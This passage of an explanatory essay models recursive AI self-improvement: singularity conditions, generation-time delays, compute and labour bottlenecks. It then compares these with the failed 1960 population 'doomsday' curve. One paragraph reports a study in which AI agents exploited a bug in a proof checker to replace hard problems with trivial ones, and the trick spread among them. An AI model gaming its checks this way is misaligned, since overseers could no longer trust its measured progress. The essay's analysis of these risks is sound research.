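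The starting pace is also hard to reconcile with another estimate by Chan and colleagues, of how many artificial researchers one company could run if AI systems matched human experts and cost about as much to run as today's. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens, the small units of text that language models produce, each day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands that AI companies now employ.

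If research labour rose a thousandfold, from thousands to millions, an exponent of 1.40 would multiply the pace of progress by 1,000^1.4, or almost 16,000. The first doubling would take about 12 minutes instead of 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues avoid this implausible forecast by starting from today's pace, but this means that the 17-month figure does not follow from combining the equation with their own workforce estimate. For the 17-month figure to hold, something the equation leaves out would have to offset nearly all of the extra labour at the start, then stop doing so as the workforce grew further.

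Chan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that the equation may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour, because economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available. The calculation shows that plausible-looking exponents can produce a large acceleration within two years, but it is much weaker evidence for that particular timetable.

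### Acceleration without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), growth that keeps accelerating always leads to a singularity, because any positive ε gives a finite t*. Ord shows that this result comes from using a power of A and does not hold for feedback in general. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to reach infinity.

A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

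t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

A has a singularity if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to be positive at every level from A₀ upwards, since otherwise A would stop growing at a finite level. With f(A) = cA^(1+ε), the integral gives the earlier formula for t*.

The condition fails for dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The relative growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is superexponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so A does not reach infinity in finite time. The solution is the double exponential A₀^(e^t), so the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

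The number of completed doublings also grows exponentially in this case. If A starts at 2, it reaches 2^n at time ln n, so the next doubling takes ln((n + 1)/n), which is roughly 1/n. The doubling times therefore shrink in the same way as the earlier series of 12/n months, whose sum has no limit.

Ord gives a possible reason why AI research might follow this equation. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows because it can learn from the others. If each researcher's contribution is proportional to log A, the total is proportional to A log A. Ord later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same equation for the same reason. Although Kurzweil made the phrase "technological singularity" famous, he thought growth towards a mathematical singularity was unlikely.

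The results for other functions show how narrow the gap is.

| dA/dt | How A grows | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| √A | As t² | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | As a double exponential | No |
| A(log A)² | As e^(1/(t*−t)) | Yes |
| A² | As 1/(t*−t) | Yes |
| e^A | As −log(t*−t) | Yes |

Squaring the logarithm is enough to restore the singularity, but Ord notes that duplicated research or increasingly scarce ideas could easily push growth back below A log A. He would consider the A log A case minor if the loop ran continuously. It becomes much more important once the model includes the time each pass round the loop takes.

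The table also shows that a singularity need not be hyperbolic. With A(log A)², A eventually grows faster than every hyperbola, while with e^A it grows more slowly than every hyperbola right up to the singularity.

These distinctions are hard to make from data. Under A log A, a 1% rise in A raises the pace of progress by about 1 + 1/(log A) per cent. With 10,000 AI researchers that is 1.11%, and with a million it is 1.07%. An economist who measured this effect at 10,000 researchers and assumed that the pace was a power of A would estimate ε at 0.11 and predict a date for a singularity, although A log A growth never produces one. In a simpler example from Ord, monthly growth rates go from 10% to 20% to 30% and continue to rise by ten points a month. A would then grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which also has no singularity.

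Whether the integral converges depends on f at every level up to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range. Ord therefore concludes that an ε above zero in the data is only limited evidence for an explosion. This matters less for the amplification claim, because a double exponential also amplifies itself, so progress would still speed up again and again. Predicting a date at which the growth must break down, however, requires an assumption about the shape of f in addition to the data.

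### Efficiency is not intelligence

In these models, A measures software efficiency, because efficiency is clearly connected to the size of the workforce. When Chan and colleagues' A reaches 512, a company can run 512 times as many artificial researchers on the same computers. The calculation does not include any increase in each researcher's intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more exactly, a "labour explosion", and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

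Efficiency comes in two kinds. Inference efficiency is how little computing a finished system needs to do its work, so a gain directly increases the number of copies that can run on the same computers. Training efficiency is how little computing developers need to build a system of a given ability. A gain in training efficiency lets them build a more capable system with the same computers, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that this is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It matters because the existing estimates of r measure training efficiency, while the argument for L = kA is strongest for inference efficiency, and nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

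Leaving out intelligence could make the model's estimates too low. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that was more effective. Chan and colleagues note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability would add more to research than the assumption of proportional labour implies.

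But efficiency could also become unlimited without making AI systems good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would let current methods succeed in fields where computers cannot check the answers. If he is right, AI systems could remain below human level in some kinds of intellectual work even after a singularity in A.

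Measuring intelligence directly would also be difficult, because researchers disagree about what to measure and have no natural scale for it. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so the same programs have improved exponentially in strength. Whether progress counts as superexponential can therefore depend on the scale.

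Whether there is a singularity depends less often on the choice of scale. If A becomes infinite at some date, so does log A. The exception is when only one of two scales has an upper limit. Ord's example is a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes on a set of tasks until, at t*, it makes none. The average time between its failures could rise to infinity at t*, while the percentage of tasks it gets right would only reach 100.

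## How delays, bottlenecks and limits change the growth

In the equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), every improvement in AI software immediately adds to the research workforce. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a singularity.

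Generation times vary widely depending on what is being improved. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, while improving the initial training of a language model takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work, can take seconds.

### The time of each pass

If every pass takes three months, only forty fit into ten years. Each pass starts from a finite level and adds a finite amount, so A is finite at every date, however large the gains are. Continuous growth under dA/dt = A² is hyperbolic, but adding A² once per fixed period produces only double-exponential growth. The same holds if the passes get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

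A singularity needs infinitely many passes in a finite time. Ord compares the case where the nth pass takes 1/n of a unit of time, here a year, with the case where it takes 1/2^n.

| Passes completed | Years elapsed if pass n takes 1/n | Years elapsed if pass n takes 1/2^n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | just under 1 |
| 1 million | 14.39 | just under 1 |

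If the nth pass of self-improvement takes 1/n years, the total time has no limit, because the third and fourth passes together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. If the nth pass instead takes 1/2^n years, infinitely many passes fit into the first year.

Ord's theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum. Even very large gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

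Two of his examples give results that look odd. In one, pass n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth pass, about two years in, it has 620 digits. This process has no singularity. In the other example, pass n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The passes take about 100.6 years in total, so the process reaches a singularity at that point, but after 50 years A has gained only about 69.

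Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. If successive three-month passes multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the average doubling time within each pass falls from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The doubling time approaches zero, but the generation time stays at three months, so no singularity can follow.

Solomonoff's chip designers avoid this problem because the faster chips they design shorten their next pass. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with working out how much faster the chips must become. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, all the passes together take only 1.64 times as long as the first one, but if it is only n times as fast, the total time is unlimited. But chip factories can't retool in ever shorter times, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero.

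### A fixed delay in the growth equation

Li, Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a continuous equation. They assume that an improvement takes a time D to deploy, so today's workforce depends on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's software:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) · (kA(t − D))^λ.

For any positive delay D, A stays finite at every date, whatever the value of the exponent r. If we write B for A^β, the equation becomes dB/dt = C·B(t − D)^r, where C is a constant. During the first D months, the right-hand side contains only past values of B, which are known and finite, so B grows by only a finite amount. Those months then supply the past values for the next D months, and the argument repeats.

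If r is above 1, growth is still superexponential. In the long run, log A grows by a factor of r every D months. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the ratio from Chan and colleagues' calibration, log A doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, A could grow from 10^3 to 10^6 in 6.4 months, to 10^12 in the next 6.4 and to 10^24 in the 6.4 after that.

The next table shows numerical solutions of the equation, using the rest of that calibration. A starts at 1 and initially grows by 15.4% a month. The delayed version assumes that A was constant before month 0.

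| Month | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Feedback without delay | Feedback with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 26 | 5 |
| 24 | 40 | Singularity at month 16.65 | 52 |
| 36 | 256 | – | about 4,800 |
| 42 | 645 | – | about 280,000 |

The delay removes the infinity and also postpones the date at which A reaches 512 from about month 15 to about month 31. Part of that postponement comes from the starting assumption, which keeps the workforce the same size for three months while ideas get harder to find. A laboratory whose artificial workforce was already growing would lose less time. By month 42 the delayed loop is far ahead of steady doubling, although log A has not yet reached its long-run pace.

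The proof requires all the extra labour to pass through the delay, so it does not cover a system with a second, instantaneous channel of feedback, as Li, Gao and colleagues point out. If that channel took seconds instead, the delay would still rule out a singularity in principle, but growth could follow a hyperbola for a long way first. Ord doubts that the fastest channels would carry growth very far. An AI system that keeps redesigning its scaffold without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

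### From human speed to machine speed

Ord expects generation times to fall towards a minimum. If each pass then keeps raising A by about the same percentage, growth goes through four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and A grows exponentially at today's pace.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and shorten each pass, so the growth rate climbs and growth is superexponential.
3. The passes reach their minimum length, and A grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
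4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In an invented example, each pass raises A by 20%. The first pass takes 26 weeks, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, down to a minimum of one week. Without that minimum, A would reach a singularity at week 260. The minimum ends the superexponential phase around week 250, after 31 passes, when A is about 285 times its starting level. A then grows by 20% a week, or about 13,000-fold a year, so most of the increase comes after the growth rate has stopped rising.

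A hyperbola could fit the second phase well and still give the wrong forecast, because it would place a singularity ten weeks after the growth rate stopped rising. Ord adds that the growth rate starts rising more slowly before the minimum is reached, so the fit would start to fail earlier.

He also warns that growth could be dangerous even without this acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and then got no faster, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade, leaving little time for safety research or public institutions to keep up.

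### Computing power as a bottleneck

Delays limit how often the self-improvement loop can run. A shortage of computing power could also limit how much each pass achieves, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If AI systems supply a thousand times as much thinking but the computing power for experiments stays the same, the gain depends on how much the extra thinking can replace experiments.

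Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power ("compute"), σ is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of compute to labour. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into a single measure of research effort:

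F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight of compute. In the table γ is one half, compute stays at 1, and labour starts at 1, so research effort also starts at 1.

| σ | Effort after a thousandfold rise in labour | Upper limit on effort |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 330 | None |

When σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit. A singularity then requires β to be negative, so that even a fixed research effort would produce ever faster growth. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. When σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. When σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)r must exceed 1. With r = 1.386, this holds only if the weight of compute is below about 28%.

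But if σ is only slightly below 1, the loop could still speed up greatly before coming near the limit. With σ = 0.9, the limit in the table is 512 times the original effort.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

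They then redefined the second input. A test at close to full scale needs more compute as the largest AI models grow, so they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that compute could support. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. On this definition, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

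Neither estimate is conclusive. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data, but accounting for training compute changed the answer, which should not have happened if the estimate's definition were right.

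*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for running experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models. A shortage of any of the three could weaken the loop.

### When AI can do only some of the research

Human labour can also be a bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption that AI systems do all the research. Like Chan and colleagues, Tadepalli doubts that many mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, and so divides research into tasks, some of which AI systems cannot yet do, no matter how many of them there are.

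Capability and efficiency then both have to improve. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit total research output. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, which implies that output can never exceed about 370 times what the human staff could produce alone if AI can do 90% of the tasks, or about 130,000 times if it can do 99%. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute is spread over more tasks and does less on each.

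An explosion requires the returns to capability and the returns to efficiency to both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the returns to efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that draw every uncertain quantity at random, an explosion occurs in 49% of draws, and efficiency has the lower returns in 80%. When the draws are ranked by the speed of efficiency progress, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and in 85% of the fastest fifth.

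The 49% is not a forecast, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. For the same reason, the model cannot resolve the conflict between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If experiments are strong complements to thinking, an explosion is less likely than the simulations suggest. The capability estimate also depends on the assumptions that the times people need for research tasks have a power-law tail and that present trends in AI performance will continue to the hardest of those tasks.

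### Objections to sustained growth

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad's 2024 work. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, ε has to stay near 0.39 through about nine doublings of software efficiency before progress becomes ten times as fast. A loop could accelerate for the first two or three doublings and then weaken.

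One reason recursive self-improvement could weaken is that research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. A company could run 20 times as many within hours by diverting computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They also estimate that better chips, more spending and better software together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year, so an 18-fold increase would take little more than a year.

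The reply makes a sharp burst of progress plausible, but it supports sustained growth less well. Computers can be moved from other work only once, and research keeps getting harder afterwards. To keep accelerating, the loop must itself generate each further increase in labour, so the outcome still depends on r. Genewein and colleagues also limit their argument to the thinking part of research, because artificial researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

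They describe several other frictions, each with a possible way round it.

| Friction | Possible way round it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Data from simulations, or from AI systems' own work |
| Money, chips or energy cannot keep growing | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks cannot reach the required ability | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning directly from the world, or large groups of AI systems |
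| Nobody can measure progress reliably | AI systems that help to build and run tests |
| Governments or companies slow development down | Competition between companies and countries may override them |

The measurement problem matters particularly for a feedback loop, which needs a way to tell whether each change was an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group, though some agents objected. If the same thing happened in AI research, the measured level of A could rise sharply without any improvement in the systems' real ability to do research.

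The need to form new concepts could make the self-improvement loop depend on physical experiments. An AI system might propose a new law of physics in seconds, but it would still have to wait for an experiment to test it. Genewein and colleagues think this could limit growth to the pace of empirical science. The effect would be weaker for research that needs only software. They leave open how much each friction matters.

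### Physical ceilings

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to derive limits from quantities that a data centre can measure. They begin with the electricity supply, subtract losses in conversion and cooling, and apply Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature that minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. The speed at which the hardware can move data sets further limits, and the tightest one applies. They write

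dI/dt ≤ Φ(I)φ(t),

where I is capability, φ(t) is the limit set by the hardware, and Φ(I) describes how the rate of improvement on given hardware depends on capability.

If φ(t) is bounded, a singularity is possible only if Φ(I) meets Ord's blow-up condition. Φ(I) would meet it by growing as I², but not by growing in proportion to I. A cap on electricity therefore does not by itself rule out a singularity in this model. The cap limits how many operations computers perform, but a software explosion is dangerous because each operation achieves more and more. Jafari and colleagues' guarantee depends on an assumption about software that cannot be checked by measuring electricity use.

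There must be some limit on how much a single operation can achieve, but a loop may stop long before reaching it. Ord lists ceilings set by silicon chips, neural networks, the available training data and weaknesses in the system that starts the process. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

Early growth would give little indication of where the ceiling lies. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), K is the ceiling and k is the relative growth rate A would have without one. When A has reached 1% of K, its relative growth rate is still 99% of k.

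## Past hyperbolic trends and how they ended

Human population growth is the best-documented hyperbolic trend that has ended. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They wrote that the population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people, unlike crowded animals, might multiply faster as their numbers grow, because they can communicate and form coalitions against natural hazards. They let the growth rate rise with the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k), where k is a positive constant. This gives the same equation as the one for self-improving AI, with ε = 1/k, and its solution is

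N = K/(t* − t)^k,

where K is another constant.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted the curve N = K/(t* − t)^k to 24 estimates of the world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.990 and t* = 2026.87, and the estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the population on this curve doubles roughly whenever the time left until t* halves. A doubling starting in 1960 should therefore have taken about 33 years, and one starting in 2016 only about five.

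The fitted date does fall in mid-November, but the paper gives it an error of 5.5 years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. As another joke, von Foerster and his coauthors ran the curve backwards to find when the population was one, and got a date 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

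### Three decades of good forecasts

Many experts dismissed the paper at once. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that *Science* printed letters calling it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that von Foerster and his colleagues replied by defending their mathematics. One objection was that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy. According to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), the demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable.

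Dorn was wrong about that. The table compares the fitted curve with rounded United Nations estimates, both for the middle of the year.

| Year | Fitted curve (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the population was slightly ahead of the curve. In 1987 the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecasts began to falter around 1993. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reports MacEachern's view that the equation did better than most demographers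 in the 1970s and 1980s.

Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Doch kein Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026* puts the end of the fit at 1975 instead. Both dates can be right, because 1975 concerns the population's growth rate and the other date concerns its size. On the curve, the growth rate rises from 1.7% a year in 1970 to 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at somewhat over 2% in the 1960s and fell below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s. By then the population was above the curve, and it stayed above it for almost two more decades.

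Anyone who checked only the totals would therefore have seen nothing wrong until about 30 years after growth stopped accelerating. The forecasts for the 1980s were accurate partly by luck, because growth in the 1960s was faster than the curve predicted and later growth was slower, so the two errors offset each other.

According to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), the world had about 8.3 billion people on the predicted date. The debate had largely turned to falling birth rates. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the global birth rate is roughly half what it was in 1960.

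### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not explain in detail why a larger population would grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, better technology produces more food from the same land, and more food supports more people.

Let P be the population and A the level of technology. In the simplest version of Kremer's model, land is fixed and output is AP^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Output per person is then AP^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. Kremer assumes that people multiply until output per person is just enough to live on. The population is therefore proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is one half, doubling A quadruples the population.

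He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, so A grows at a relative rate gP, where g is a constant. The population then grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A does, which gives

dP/dt = (g/(1 − α))P².

This is hyperbolic growth with ε equal to 1, very close to the 1.01 that follows from von Foerster's k.

Kremer assumes that a fixed population can improve technology by the same percentage forever. The same assumption weakens Solomonoff's model of AI research, but Kremer's feedback loop between population and technology can work without it. With the exponents λ and β from Jones's idea production function, population growth still accelerates as long as λ/(1 − α) exceeds β. If λ is 1 and α is one half, β only has to be below 2, because each improvement in technology adds so many people.

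Kremer tested the mechanism on regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If ideas come from people, regions with room for more people should have advanced faster. By about 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania was further behind, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order fits Kremer's theory, but the comparison covers only five regions, which also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

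Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, also thinks the hyperbola may reflect a real feedback of this kind. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, he says that the curve fits the data from 1600 to about the mid-20th century remarkably well. Much of the acceleration came from falling death rates, especially among children. Once few children died, further declines could add little growth. People also began to want fewer children, and surveys almost everywhere now find that they want about two.

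In Kremer's terms, people kept having ideas and ideas kept producing more food, but more food no longer led to larger families. In a fuller version of his model, population growth falls once incomes are high enough. Technology could still improve, but, as in Jones's model, the number of potential inventors no longer rose in step with it.

In models of self-improving AI, computers running better software replace larger families as the source of new researchers, which restores the link from new ideas to more researchers. The history of population therefore supports the amplification claim up to a point. A loop between ideas and researchers probably did speed up growth for centuries, but the loop was very slow because each new researcher took about two decades to grow up.

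### One curve or several steps

Economists have asked the same question about world output, which grows with income per person as well as population. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbola with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his model, a shock that enlarges the economy also makes it grow faster afterward, so luck at one time affects all later growth.

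Roodman could therefore simulate many possible futures from the same fit. Nearly all of them reach a singularity, at dates spread over several decades with a median of 2047, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite. He concludes that steady growth is not the natural state of the world economy, and that an explosion or a collapse may be more likely over the long run. When he adds natural resources that growth can use up, some versions of the model boom and then crash.

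In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson had instead interpreted much the same history as three eras of exponential growth. Output doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under modern industry. Farming took over from hunting fairly abruptly, but the change to industry was smoother, which Hanson attributes to industry complementing farming instead of replacing it.

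He estimates that output multiplied by a few hundred in each era and grew roughly a hundred times as fast as in the era before. If "a few hundred" means 300, the growth rate rises from era to era in proportion to output raised to the power ln 100/ln 300, or about 0.8. A smooth curve through such steps would be close to a hyperbola, so a good hyperbolic fit over ten thousand years does not show that growth accelerated smoothly.

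Hanson's steps could also lead to a singularity. If they continued forever, each era would be about a hundredth as long as the one before, and the total time would be finite. But they would give less warning than a hyperbola, on which the growth rate climbs visibly for a long time before it becomes extreme. Within one of Hanson's eras the growth rate is constant, so a forecaster has no acceleration to extrapolate. Hanson tentatively suggested that a new era might begin within a century and that output might then double in days.

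Recent history fits Hanson's model better than a single hyperbola. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3% a year recently, whereas a hyperbola requires the rate to keep rising. But his only evidence for a next step is two earlier ones, and his model has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola. Both readings also rely on rough guesses about the distant past, because nobody measured the world's population or output in 5000 BC.

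### The singularity as a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette, who treat a singularity as the sign of a change of regime, kept the single accelerating curve. In their 2001 paper they fitted population and economic output, and found each compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. The population growth rate had peaked around 1970, so they concluded that the change of regime had already begun.

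They also proposed that it began early because a real system's finite size and friction round off the sharp singularity in the equation. The growth rate peaked, by their estimate, about 80 years before the singularity. They considered the change fairly abrupt because 80 years is only 4% of the roughly 2,000 years over which they had documented the acceleration.

No population can be infinite, so the formula must fail before t*. How early it fails depends on what limits growth. On von Foerster's curve, the relative growth rate is k/(t* − t), so if that rate cannot exceed some maximum m, the curve must fail at least k/m years before t*.

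The length of pregnancy is a weak limit. The curve reaches a doubling time of nine months about a year and a half before t*, so under this limit alone it could have continued until 2025. The number of children women can have is a much stronger limit. Even the fastest-growing countries have rarely sustained natural growth of more than about 4% a year. With m = 0.04, the curve must fail about 25 years before t*, in early 2002.

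Used this way, a singularity date gives a deadline for the end of the trend, if the fit is right and the limit is known. The limit is much harder to find for the hyperbolas that researchers have fitted to AI data. A factory or an experiment may set a minimum length for each pass of the loop, as in Ord's account of growth settling at machine speed, but nobody has measured that minimum.

### Whether the fit foretold the change

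In the curve's favour, it revealed a real instability that a forecaster using an ordinary exponential would have missed. Someone who trusted the curve in 1960 and knew how fast populations can grow could have correctly predicted that the acceleration would end by about 2002. Exponential growth at a steady 2% a year would have given no such deadline, because that rate never becomes biologically impossible.

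But the deadline depends on the estimated singularity date, which is unstable. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve, and suggests that a singularity around 2100 with k at 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit. With the same 4% limit, that curve could run until about 2071. Johansen and Sornette's date is 25 years later than von Foerster's, which is more than the two stated errors combined.

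Growth also stopped accelerating long before either date, within a few years of the 1960 paper, when the predicted singularity was still more than 60 years away. The 4% error in Johansen and Sornette's paper looks small because it divides 80 years by two millennia, most of which saw little growth. A government planning schools or food supplies would have cared about the 80 years. Johansen and Sornette also wrote three decades after the peak in the growth rate, so they were explaining a change of regime that had already started rather than forecasting it.

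The data also contained no sign that the turn was near. Just before it, the population was growing faster than the curve, so a forecaster comparing the two in the early 1960s would have had more reason to expect an early doomsday than a slowdown.

Von Foerster and his colleagues were closer to right about the kind of change. They wrote that people could control their own numbers, and called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, as a thermostat holds a temperature. This would mean cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The birth rate did fall by about half, in most countries without the heavy taxes on large families that they mentioned as one possible method.

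Their equation could not predict this outcome, though, since the same curve could have ended in famine, war, or a slow levelling-off. Demographers already knew by 1960 that birth rates in Europe had fallen as countries grew richer and fewer children died. That was better evidence about how the trend would end than the 24 population estimates, even though many demographers' numerical forecasts were less accurate than the equation's for a while.

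In *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall revisited the paper in *Science*. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, he found nothing wrong with the mathematics. He thinks the mistake was treating a temporary pattern as a universal law, and that people who now extrapolate falling birth rates to an empty planet are repeating it. He also warns that current progress in AI may be real and important but won't necessarily accelerate forever.

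Rocha (2026) replies in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that this was von Foerster's own point. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, says von Foerster wanted to show that it is hopeless to predict an adaptive system from a fixed model, and to urge people to act before the planet's limits forced them to. The discussion of the "peoplo-stat" supports Rocha, although the spirited defence that von Foerster and his colleagues gave of their calculations suggests that they took the curve more seriously than the joke implies. If Rocha is right, the forecast was conditional, and its failure is not evidence against the feedback behind it.

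Positive feedback in human population growth lasted for centuries and ended without an extreme event, which is important for the dragon-king thesis. The population left its hyperbolic curve while growing at only about 2% a year, then slowed gradually, like one of Sornette's bubbles that end in a plateau. A stretched metal bar, by contrast, stays on its curve almost until it breaks, because nothing weakens the feedback before then.

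AI could leave its curve in a similar way if developers put less of each gain back into research. Li and colleagues show that diverting effort this way can raise the threshold for an explosion. Suppose the share of AI labour that goes into AI research falls in proportion to A^(−δ). Research labour then grows as A^(1−δ), and ε drops from λ − β to λ(1 − δ) − β. With Chan's exponents, ε reaches zero when δ is about 0.28, meaning the share falls by about 18% each time A doubles. However, an AI company that cuts back on research risks losing its lead to one that does not, a competitive pressure that parents did not face when they chose smaller families.

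## Fitting accelerating curves to AI capability data

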